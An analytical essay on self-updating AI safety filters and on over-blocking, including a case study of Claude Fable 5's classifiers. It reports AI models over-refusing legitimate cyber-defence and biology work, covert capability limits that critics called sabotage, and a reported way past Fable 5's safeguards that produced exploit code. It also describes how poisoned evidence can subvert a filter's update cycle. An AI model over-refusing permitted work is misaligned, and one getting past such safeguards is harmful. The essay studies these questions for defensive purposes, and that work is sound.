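The review could be done by a person who examines the new filter and can refuse to release it, or by an automated check for software faults. If people do it, they act at a third point in the cycle, and the two hours of human work don't include their time. If software does it, then in an ordinary round nobody looks at the generated samples or the finished filter before it starts blocking customers' requests. It is also unclear what the review examines, how long it takes and whether it has ever rejected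 a filter. Without these details, SESG isn't good evidence that a company can safely do without human approval at release, because the company may have had a person approve each filter.

Some human work isn't counted at all. Customers who report missed requests do part of the detection. Someone also has to label the tests, and Ming and colleagues don't specify who does. The test for one threat, false claims about which country a territory belongs to, contains 3,829 requests. Labelling them by hand at thirty seconds each would take almost 32 hours. The manual method would need such a test too, so the comparison between the two methods may still be fair. But a round probably takes more than two hours of human work, and another company that plans for only two may end up without a reliable test.

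### Why a person confirms the evidence

The human confirmation slows SESG down, and Ming and colleagues list it as a limitation. They keep it because it makes the cycle "hard to poison". The evidence for a round comes partly from traffic, which anyone who can send requests can influence. Thirty misleading examples could shape 4,000 samples, and the samples that pass the checks stay in the training data of every later version.

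*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes the same problem in software that writes signatures against worms. It assumes that every sample labelled as malicious really is malicious, which favours the defender, but the attacker still decides what else the samples contain. The software may build its signature around an incidental feature and then miss later attacks that lack it. In one scenario, the researchers' own earlier system, Polygraph, could normally have stopped a worm after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines, but with misleading samples the worm reached 33%.

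Planted evidence can also make a filter block too much. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006), Chung and Mok demonstrated attacks that manipulate a signature generator so that the defence cuts off legitimate service. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), they argued that rejecting new signatures that match stored normal traffic doesn't solve the problem when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. From their analysis and experiments with two signature generators, they concluded that such attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. A test on stored harmless requests is still worth running, but an operator can't rely on it alone when someone is trying to manipulate the cycle.

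Newsome and colleagues suggested three remedies: using learning methods that tolerate malicious training data, training on malicious samples that don't come from an attacker, and analysing which features of a sample make the attack work. SESG partly applies the last two. For a new jailbreak technique, it uses the examples only to learn the form and takes the requests from Sangfor's collection. The blue team's written description also identifies the features that matter. The protection is probably weaker for a new harmful subject, because the software then imitates the examples directly and may also copy their incidental features.

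A person who confirms the evidence is most useful against attempts to make the filter block legitimate requests. If a group of requests is plainly harmless, the blue team can reject it before training begins. Misleading samples of the kind Newsome and colleagues studied are much harder to spot because their labels are correct. The reviewer has to consider not only whether each example is harmful, but also whether the examples share an irrelevant feature and why so many of them arrived together.

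Leaving this decision to a detector means that a threat it misses never starts a round. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, an earlier self-updating filter, its detector missed two of the six threats.

### Four places to put a human gate

A human gate is a point where the cycle can't continue until a person approves. That person can only catch faults that already exist at the time of the review.

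| Position of the gate | What a person can catch | What a person can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the failure | False alarms, harmless changes in traffic, crudely planted evidence | Threats that nobody has noticed, and mistakes that the software makes later |
| The policy text | A boundary in the wrong place, missing exemptions | Software that misapplies a sound boundary |
| The batch | Wrong labels, missing topics, harmless samples that are too easy | What the model learns from the batch, and damage to earlier defences |
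| The release | Missed threats, blocked legitimate requests and lost defences, if tests or traffic reveal them | Faults that the tests share with the training data |

In SESG, the blue team confirms the threat and writes the policy boundary in one step, which combines the gates for the failure and the policy text. This saves time, but the two tasks require different skills. Someone who is good at recognising attacks may not know which legitimate uses resemble them.

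The gambling boundary counts help with deciding how much money to stake as assistance with gambling, and it exempts text that discourages gambling. A request for help setting a weekly limit on stakes, from someone who is trying to gamble less, could fall on either side. A person confirming the failure would have no reason to think of this case, because the 30 examples are requests that the filter should have blocked. If the software then treated such requests as harmful, its labels could look consistent with the boundary to anyone reading the batch, and a release test based on that boundary wouldn't reveal the problem either. The problem is easiest to find by having someone read the policy text, preferably someone who knows something about problem gambling.

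People can also object to a filter's purpose at the stage where its policy text is reviewed. Sangfor's categories of harm follow the content rules of the country where the filter operates, and they include damaging the nation's reputation and denying fundamental state institutions. The blue team can confirm that the filter missed something these rules prohibit, but that doesn't establish whether the rules are justified. This question is more urgent in a faster cycle because a new prohibition can take effect within a day.

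Errors can also enter when software turns an approved policy text into training data. In *Fence* (2026), one model generates training data from a written definition of the filter's purpose and some safe example requests, and a second model criticises the samples so that the first can improve them. The second model judges only whether a sample looks real or synthetic, not whether it violates the policy. A developer could therefore approve a good definition and still get realistic samples with the wrong labels, unless something else checks the labels.

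Requiring a person to approve each batch can catch such mistakes, as well as samples that have the right label but would teach the filter the wrong rule. Ming and colleagues give an example of a harmless sample for the gambling threat, a question about how banks can use data analysis to prevent illegal flows of money. The label is clearly right, but the question doesn't mention gambling, so a filter could classify it correctly while blocking everything about gambling. One example doesn't show that the whole batch had this weakness. If it did, a reviewer would probably notice after reading a few dozen samples, provided they looked at what the samples had in common and not only at the labels.

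The release is the only one of the four positions where a person can judge the finished filter. Some faults, such as damage to an earlier defence, don't exist until training is over. But the reviewer mostly sees test results, and any mistake in the boundary carries over into them. The reviewer is also under more pressure to approve, because by this stage the company has paid for the training, the threat is active in its customers' traffic, and a rejection could mean another 14 hours of generating, checking and training.

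If a company has only two hours of human attention per round, Sangfor's choice to use them at the start is reasonable. The software uses the boundary both to write the samples and to check them, so its checks are poorly suited to finding errors in the boundary itself. But a company whose only human review is at the start relies on software for everything afterwards. A second review at release would add the most if the reviewer had not written the boundary and could see, from a replay comparison, which real requests only the new filter would block. Those requests can expose a bad boundary even when every test score is above 95.

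## How do generated filters come to miss harmful requests?

A filter can score above 95 on every test and still miss most harmful requests of a particular kind. This can happen even if no component fails, because each one relies solely on the others' output. Published systems show five ways this happens.

### The search finds only what its detector can notice

A cycle can't repair a failure that its detector doesn't register. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, describe a filter that retrains itself whenever it meets an unusual request. A small language model gives each request a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a separate calculation measures how unusual the request is. It compares the model's internal numbers for the request with those for its training examples:

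novelty = the smaller of (distance to the average safe example, distance to the average unsafe example)

The distances account for how much the training examples normally vary. If the result exceeds a threshold, the request triggers an update. Otherwise nothing changes, even if the filter's verdict was wrong.

This works well for jailbreaks that change the form of a request. Yang and colleagues disguised 1,050 harmful requests with ten known techniques, such as encoding them or translating them into Zulu, and the detector caught 992 (about 95%). The filter then needed a median of only two updates to reach its best performance on a technique. But the training and test examples for this second experiment came from those 992 requests, so it doesn't measure how well the filter handles attacks that the detector misses.

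All ten techniques also changed the form of the request. Ming and colleagues ran a harder test of AdaptiveGuard, using Sangfor's six threats. Two of these were false claims in ordinary sentences, one about which country a territory belongs to and the other about what to do in an emergency. The detector flagged neither as unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never updated, and its F1 scores on them were 18.80 and 70.05.

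The higher score is weak evidence of partial success, because the emergency test contains 128 harmful requests and only 56 harmless ones, so a filter that blocked everything would score 82. On the territorial claims, an F1 of 18.80 means the filter caught between 10% and 20% of the harmful requests, depending on how many harmless ones it blocked.

On the other four threats, the detector marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. Ming and colleagues still trained AdaptiveGuard on all of them, which was generous to a rival of their own system. One of the four threats was gambling, which also consists of ordinary text, so it is hard to predict from a description of a threat whether a detector will flag it.

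GuardrailAgent, the system of Chang and colleagues, has a similar limit, because it learns only from attacks that its request check misses and its answer check catches. In a test restricted to jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the request check missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught 15.9% of those. Out of 1,000 such attacks, the system would learn from about 22, and about 115 would pass both checks undetected.

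Designers usually respond by adding detectors that work differently. Sangfor's novelty score compares the meaning of requests, and the company also relies on customer reports. The reports are probably the better safeguard, because a customer can object to a request that looks statistically ordinary. But customers only report harm that they notice and mind. Unlike a bank that objects to gambling, a user who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to complain.

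### The generator and the judge share errors

The low catch rate of GuardrailAgent's second check could mean that the check is weak against all attacks or that it misses the same attacks as the first check. To find out, one would need its catch rate on the attacks that the first check stopped. The same question applies when one model writes training samples and another checks their labels.

Suppose that each of these models gets 10% of the labels wrong. A wrong label reaches the training data only if both models make the mistake, and how often that happens depends on the correlation between their errors:

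share that both get wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the error rate of each model, and r is the correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For a batch of 4,000 samples, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Wrong labels that remain | Share of the writer's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40 | 90% |
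| 0.5 | 5.5% | 220 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 400 | 0% |

The checker is right 90% of the time in every row, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it is. If the shared error is mistaking some kind of harmful request for a harmless one, the remaining samples will teach the filter to allow that kind of request.

Published systems rarely report this correlation, but conditions that could produce it are common. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) used one of Meta's Llama models to write variants of known attacks, another as the filter, and a third to decide which attacks had succeeded. Models from one family are likely to have similar weaknesses. Nothing in the results suggests that shared errors distorted them, but the experiment couldn't have revealed such errors because it used the third model's verdicts as the ground truth.

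Peng and colleagues found that many of the generated attacks were not faithful to the originals. One was supposed to be a request for bomb-making instructions but was instead a request for a household device that could warn a community in an emergency. An independent checker should catch that mistake, but one that judged the request by its alarming tone might not.

One remedy is to generate samples with several models. SESG's samples come from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, models from three different companies. This helps against the quirks of a single model, but all three were weak in the low-resource language that caused SESG's only reported failure.

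The rules that Sangfor's checker takes from the blue team's boundary also help. The checker looks for legitimate purposes, such as academic analysis, in samples labelled harmful, and for disguised harm in samples labelled harmless. These rules probably remove many shared errors of judgement, but not those that come from the boundary itself, because the writing model follows it too.

### The filter learns the form of its examples

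Even when its training examples are labeled correctly, a filter may learn how the harmful ones were written rather than what makes a request harmful. Yang and colleagues gave LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta, 100 plain harmful requests, and it blocked 72% of them. When they disguised the same requests in three different ways, LlamaGuard blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

Peng and colleagues tested how much a few examples of an attack help in blocking more like it. They took one observed example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model make 1,000 attempts at new variants of each. A classifier trained on the variants reduced the success of further attacks by 99.6% if they used the same strategy, and by 93.6% if they used an altered version of it. Both reductions are large, but the altered versions kept 6.4% of their original success, 16 times the 0.4% that remained for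 the same strategy.

The alterations were also modest. One strategy switched from one simple code to another, and a second hid the request in a paragraph instead of a table or a program. The classifier had seen at least one example of every strategy in the experiment, so the 93.6% isn't evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that block matching requests. These patterns worked well against the same strategies but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones. This is a drawback for reviewers, who can read patterns more easily than a trained classifier.

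A filter can learn to detect an attack more easily if examples of the attack are similar. Chang and colleagues found that GuardrailAgent detected nearly all attacks based on a fixed template after seeing a few of them, but did much worse on attacks that a language model rewrites repeatedly, because their wording varies more. Its average detection rate of 80% after learning from its own misses includes both kinds, so an operator who mostly faces the varied kind should expect a lower rate.

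A more demanding test is to train a filter on several families of attack and test it on one it has never seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports such a test with four families, in which recall averaged 99.98% with no false positives. This is the best evidence that a filter can learn more than the form of its examples. However, this filter only has to catch attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model. All four families share that goal, while a general safety filter has to recognise many kinds of harm.

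Results can also depend heavily on which family of attacks the testers choose. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best attempts, got 3% of its attacks past a filter. A search directed by a language model got 19% past the same filter, although it had a median of 24 tries per request and the genetic search had 720. A reviewer who saw only the genetic search results would have chosen this filter as the strongest safeguard in the comparison.

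Even a large test set can be narrow. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines a published collection of attack prompts that all contain the same request and differ mainly in the text added to it. A detector could do well on this collection by recognising that one request. The paper therefore uses a new set with 850 different requests.

SESG's results on the three collections of published attacks are the strongest evidence on the other side. Sangfor's original filter caught only 56% to 70% of the attacks in each collection. The latest version caught far more, although it never trained on them. Ming and colleagues conclude that a round teaches the filter the technique itself, not just the form it takes in Sangfor's traffic. That is fair, but SESG had already had a round for each of the three techniques (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation).

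To see how the filter handles unfamiliar threats, it is better to look at its F1 scores before each threat had its own round:

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
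| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Rounds for other threats raised a threat's score by 3 to 11 points in total, while its own round raised it by 11 to 74 points. SESG's filter therefore generalises well within a technique or subject but much less well to new ones. After six rounds, the next unfamiliar threat might still get through about as easily as the earlier ones did.

### A new round weakens an old defence

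Training a filter to stop a new threat can change the weights that stop older ones, making the filter worse at stopping them. SESG limits such losses to 5 points, but it compares each new filter only with the one before it. A defence could therefore fall from 98 to 68 over six rounds, losing 5 points each time, without breaking the rule. If the rule compared each new filter with the best earlier score, it would reject the second loss.

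SESG's scores did not drift in this way. The largest decline was for classical Chinese, the first threat to have its own round, where the score fell from 96.7 to 95.2 over three rounds and later recovered to 96.2. The scores probably stayed stable mainly because the examples from earlier rounds remain in the training data.

But the fifth round shows how losses could accumulate. Before the repair stage, all four earlier defences scored between 1.5 and 2 points lower than in the previous version. These losses were well within the limit, so they didn't trigger the repair. The repair ran only because the filter had scored 93.5 on the new threat, below the required 95, and it happened to restore the older defences too. If that score had been 95, the filter would have gone into service with the older defences still weakened.

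The repair also reduced the score on mathematical notation from 73.2 to 68.7. The rule couldn't detect this drop because a rule of this kind protects only the defences on its list, and that threat had not yet had a round.

Yang and colleagues limit the damage by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. With this method, AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary requests stayed at about 85. The evidence that it still blocks earlier attacks is weaker. Yang and colleagues trained one filter on ten attacks in sequence and report that it blocked 100% of each, but according to their description, they tested it on each attack right after training on that attack. The results therefore show that the filter could still learn the tenth attack, but not that it still blocked the first. Testing it on all ten attacks at the end would have shown whether it did.

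### The score improves but the filter doesn't

A cycle keeps changes that raise its score, even if they don't improve the filter. In Huang and colleagues' software test, for example, some patches stopped an attack by breaking the application. A filter test has a similar problem if the judge counts a garbled answer as a successful defence. The attack got past the filter and failed only because the answer was useless, so a slightly different wording might succeed.

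Wang and colleagues distinguish between the share of attacks that pass the filter and the share that produce a harmful answer. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 attacks, and the main model refuses or gives garbled answers to 50 of the remaining 60. Only 10% of the attacks succeed, although 60% pass the filter. If the operator switches to a model that stops only 20 of those 60, the success rate rises to 40% without any change to the filter.

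Counting attacks that would have failed anyway can also make a filter look better than it is. GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of all the jailbreak prompts aimed at one model, but only 88.5% of those that had produced harmful answers. Its miss rate for these successful attacks was therefore 11.5%, almost twice the 6.1% for all attacks.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights on examples that were all attacks. The filter then blocked 100% of the attacks in the test, but it had probably come to block almost everything. Its F1 score on ordinary requests was between 80.0 and 80.1 for all ten techniques. A filter that blocked everything would score 80.3, because the ordinary test contains 640 harmful requests and 314 harmless ones. An operator who loosened the retrained filter enough to make it usable might find that it missed many attacks again.

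Peng and colleagues guarded against this by adjusting their trained classifier's threshold until the system refused as many requests as before, so the fall in successful attacks couldn't come simply from blocking more. They made the adjustment on the training data, and refusals still rose slightly on a collection of ordinary conversations, but holding refusals constant is a good way to compare two filters.

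### Where human review helps

Reading individual cases is most useful for finding false successes. A person reading 50 cases that the cycle counted as defences can see which requests the filter blocked, which the main model refused, and which produced a garbled answer. At thirty seconds each, this takes 25 minutes. Reading helps less if the reader lacks the expertise to tell whether an answer is dangerous, as may happen with chemistry.

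People can also measure shared errors by labelling a sample without seeing the models' labels. In the example with two 10% error rates, a sample of 200 would contain about 2 cases that both models got wrong if their errors were independent, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. But people who apply the same faulty boundary as the models will make the same mistakes.

A reviewer would quickly notice a batch that repeats one request hundreds of times. But reading a varied batch won't show whether the filter has learned the content of the requests or their form. The reviewer can contribute more by choosing a family of attacks to keep out of the training data and insisting that the filter be tested on it.

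Reading a generated filter hardly helps reviewers notice that older defences have weakened, because no single rule or example shows the loss. People should decide which earlier version to compare the filter against and which threats to include, and software can do the rest.

Threats that the detector misses are the hardest for reviewers to find. Reviewers can read a sample of the requests that the detector classified as ordinary, but if one in 10,000 belongs to a missed threat, reading 500 gives only about a 5% chance of finding one. Customers, subject specialists and speakers of less common languages are more likely to help because they can start from a harm they know about and check whether the filter stops it. Neither approach can put an upper bound on attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

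## How do generated filters come to block legitimate use?

The easiest way to make a filter miss fewer harmful requests is to make it block more of everything. An attack-and-defence cycle can push a filter this way without anyone deciding that it should. An operator can also choose a broad filter because it considers a missed attack much worse than a blocked question. Users can't tell accidental overblocking from deliberate overblocking, but better training data fixes only the accidental kind, while the deliberate kind requires a change of policy.

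### Cycles that count only attacks

If a cycle scores a filter only on the attacks it stops, the filter will tend to block more over many rounds, even if each change is small. Testing on harmless requests counteracts this, but a cycle can still favour blocking in other ways. For example, SESG's triggers and repair stage both prioritise missed harmful requests over false alarms. That is defensible in a security product, and SESG offsets it by making half of its generated samples harmless.

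In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how a filter affected both harmful and harmless prompts. They screened requests to a small language model with Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, and blocked any request that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful. The share of 720 harmful prompts that the system answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but the share of 250 harmless prompts that it refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. If only the harmful prompts had been tested, the filter would have looked like an almost complete success.

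The 10.8% doesn't predict the rate in ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts come from XSTest, a public test of exaggerated caution. The figures for harmful prompts are approximate, because a prompt counts as "answered" whenever the model didn't refuse. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts, 34 were harmful.

A second check can also add false alarms. In another version of the system, requests with a middling score went to the language model, and Jev judged the answer instead. This check blocked seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. Jev received each answer without the request, which may explain some of the mistakes. One of the six harmless prompts asked how best to choke an opponent in judo, and the answer probably looked worse without the question.

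### Harmless examples that are too easy

If a filter's harmless examples don't resemble the harmful ones, it can label them all correctly by blocking a whole topic or style. Sangfor's deployed filter had this problem with role-play before SESG's first round, blocking 66.87% of harmless role-play requests in tests. After the role-play round, it blocked 1.71%, while recall rose only from 97.4% to 97.7%. Almost all of the measured improvement therefore came from blocking fewer harmless requests, although Ming and colleagues present role-play as a jailbreak technique that the filter let through.

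The SESG paper doesn't explain why the original filter was so strict. It was probably because the filter's training data contained role-play mainly as a form of attack. SESG's remedy fits this explanation, because it rewrites harmless requests in the new form to teach the filter that the form alone isn't dangerous.

Before any of the rounds, the role-play filter blocked two out of three harmless requests in its test, yet role-play had the highest F1 score of the six threats, at 84. The published rates imply that the test contains about twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored about 80. Someone who ranked the threats by F1 would have repaired role-play last.

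On gambling, the original filter made both kinds of error at once. It missed more than half of the harmful requests and still blocked 17.79% of the harmless ones. Ming and colleagues tried four mixtures of training data for this threat:

| Training data for the gambling round | Samples | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything generated | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Only samples the current filter found hard | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
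| Hard samples, plus easy ones mostly from the harmful side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| SESG's mixture | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

The last two mixtures contain the same hard samples. Compared with SESG's mixture, the other has 380 more easy harmful samples and 140 fewer easy harmless ones. This raised the number of harmless requests wrongly blocked in the test from 6 to 32, out of 399. A filter seems to need plenty of easy harmless samples on the same topic as well as the hard ones. Ming and colleagues report one result per mixture and don't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

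The fault in the third mixture was in its proportions, not its labels, and only a test on harmless gambling requests revealed it.

### Words that look like attacks

People who defend computer systems use much the same vocabulary as people who attack them, so they are a good test of whether a model judges a request by its words. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports a study of 2,390 requests by the data and testing company Scale AI. They came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, and language models refused 12.2% of them. The rate depended heavily on the task:

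| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means making a system more difficult to attack, for example by shutting down unused services. It is odd that hardening had the highest rate, because it is among the most clearly defensive tasks on the list.

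Campbell attributes the refusals to vocabulary, because a request was 2.72 times as likely to be refused if it contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". This is plausible, but those words are also more common in tasks that involve attackers' tools, so part of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. The study also includes no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much harm the same refusals prevented.

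Students who said they had permission were refused more often. When the researchers removed statements of authorisation from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model can't verify such a claim, so ignoring it would be reasonable, but counting it against the user is harder to justify. Attackers do make the same claims, though, and a model may have learned to associate them with harmful requests. Campbell recommends that operators establish authorisation through the system itself instead of leaving a model to judge it from the prompt.

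Scale's study measured refusals by the models, not by a separate filter, but a filter trained on generated data can learn the same shortcut if attack words are common in the harmful samples and rare in the harmless ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found similar errors in Jev, which gave the judo question a harm score of 0.88 but a question about sniping a local politician only 0.47. An operator can adjust a threshold in minutes, but no threshold could allow the first question and block the second.

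### Why a small error rate still blocks many people

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose that one million requests reach a filter, 100 of them harmful, and that its recall is 95%:

| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | about 3,800 |
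| Precision | 16% | 2.4% |

The two false positive rates are assumptions, chosen to match the size of the refusal figures published for the newer and older versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Five out of six blocked requests are harmless at the lower rate, and about 39 out of 40 at the higher rate.

Better recall would barely improve precision here. If the filter in the first column caught all 100 harmful requests, its precision would rise only from 16% to 17%. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could block at most about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

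A filter with low precision can still be worth using. Blocking 500 harmless requests in a million may be justified if the filter also stops 95 requests for help with a weapon, especially when the 500 users get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. But if 2,000 of the million requests are about virology and all 500 false alarms are among them, the filter blocks a quarter of the virology requests while its overall false positive rate stays at 0.05%.

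An F1 score gives little warning of any of this. Take a balanced test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and a filter that catches every harmful request but also blocks 105 harmless ones:

precision = 1,000 / 1,105 = 90.5%

F1 = 2 × 0.905 × 1 / (0.905 + 1) = 0.95

This filter would reach the score of 95 that SESG requires for a new threat, even though it blocks 10.5% of harmless requests. If a test has twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones, as Sangfor's role-play test does, a filter could block about 21% of the harmless requests and still pass.

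If a filter blocked 10.5% of the harmless requests in the million, it would stop about 105,000 of them, and fewer than one blocked request in a thousand would be harmful. It would normally block a much smaller share of harmless requests in real traffic, because tests tend to use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. F1 doesn't show how much smaller, so a reviewer also needs the false positive rates for difficult cases and for ordinary traffic.

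### Claude Fable 5: a subject blocked on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of approved users. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified of the switch.

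Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

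Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 "for the time being". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) confirms that the launch filter was intended to block almost all biology queries, and that it did so. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

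This is a good argument for a temporary measure. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so they were hardly worse off than before the launch, and everyone else got a better model. It is less convincing as a defence of every block. Anthropic needed about two months to produce a classifier that allowed most everyday health and educational questions, and it hasn't said whether an earlier version could have allowed the simplest of them.

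According to the launch announcement, fallbacks affect users in less than 5% of sessions. That figure averages over all users, including the many who never ask about biology. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the average would still be below 5%.

### What outside testers found

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent study of the launch settings, tested Fable 5 by subject on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. It blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8, tested for comparison, answered all 120.

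The study used only 15 questions per subject, so the higher block rate for high-school biology than for virology could be due to chance. But it is large enough to show that the filter routinely blocked ordinary coursework.

The giraffe question is harmless, so blocking it was a false positive. But the classifier was correctly applying a policy of blocking almost all biology, so more training on the same policy would only have made it block such questions more reliably.

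*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from professional testers who had trouble scoring Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI scored the model at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the index averages many subjects.

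Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal for a flagged request unless they had switched on the fallback themselves. For those who hadn't, the lower science score of 55.56% was realistic, not just an artefact of strict marking.

Other testers found smaller effects. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. The model refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI also reported that the model refused nearly all cybersecurity questions, while the MMLU study found no blocks on that subject. The MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, so the classifier may have responded mainly to requests for practical work.

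The Batch mainly objects that benchmarks measure what a model can do, while customers need to know how much of that capability they will get. Silicon Canals reports more specific complaints from scientists. When journalists tested the model by asking what mitochondria are, the question went to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the classifier fired on practically the first turn of new coding sessions. This may be because the classifiers check everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a file, a search result or a stored memory can trigger a block, so a researcher whose project files mention diseases might be blocked before asking a question.

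### Blocks that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also limited its help with developing advanced language models, without notice to the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

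Anthropic apologised within two days and made these blocks visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation, which is relevant to over-blocking in general. Attackers can probe a visible filter until they find the limits of what it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible filter can block a narrower range of requests and, according to Anthropic, would produce "very few false positives".

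The first half of this is probably right, because an attacker who gets no sign of a block has more trouble finding the filter's boundary. But users can't report a block they can't see, so nobody outside the company could have checked the claim about false positives. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of block altogether.

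### A repair that blocked more harmless work

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access to them. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for that increase.

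The new classifier may have improved safety only slightly. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the classifier therefore made ordinary programming harder in order to block something already widely available. The company had a reason beyond safety to accept this, because it was working with the government to get the export controls lifted, which happened on 30 June. A filter can become broader because a failure attracts attention, even if that failure did little harm.

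The same announcement describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A classifier can't separate harmful from harmless requests exactly, so the company sets the boundary well inside the harmless range so that fewer harmful requests get through. With the margin in place, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter also usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

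A wide margin is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it doesn't by itself show that a filter is strong. In a statement about access to the models, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were so strong that many users had complained they were too broad. Such complaints are evidence of false positives but not of recall, because a filter can block harmless requests and still miss a well-disguised attack. The statement also mentions thousands of hours of attempted attacks, which are much better evidence of strength.

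In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, divided into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
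| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, configuring firewalls | Allow |

This document helps a reviewer distinguish mistaken blocks from deliberate ones. Anthropic regards blocks in the benign category as likely false positives. Several of the tasks in Scale's study belong there, including incident response and malware analysis. But a professional penetration tester with a signed contract falls into the second category, so a block on that person's work counts as the filter working as intended, though people affected by the filter may reasonably disagree.

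### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

Anthropic made its main change in biology in August, when it rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out which harmless uses are exempt and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised text. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85% across its products. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Claude Opus 5, so the company doesn't yet recommend Fable 5 for professional biology.

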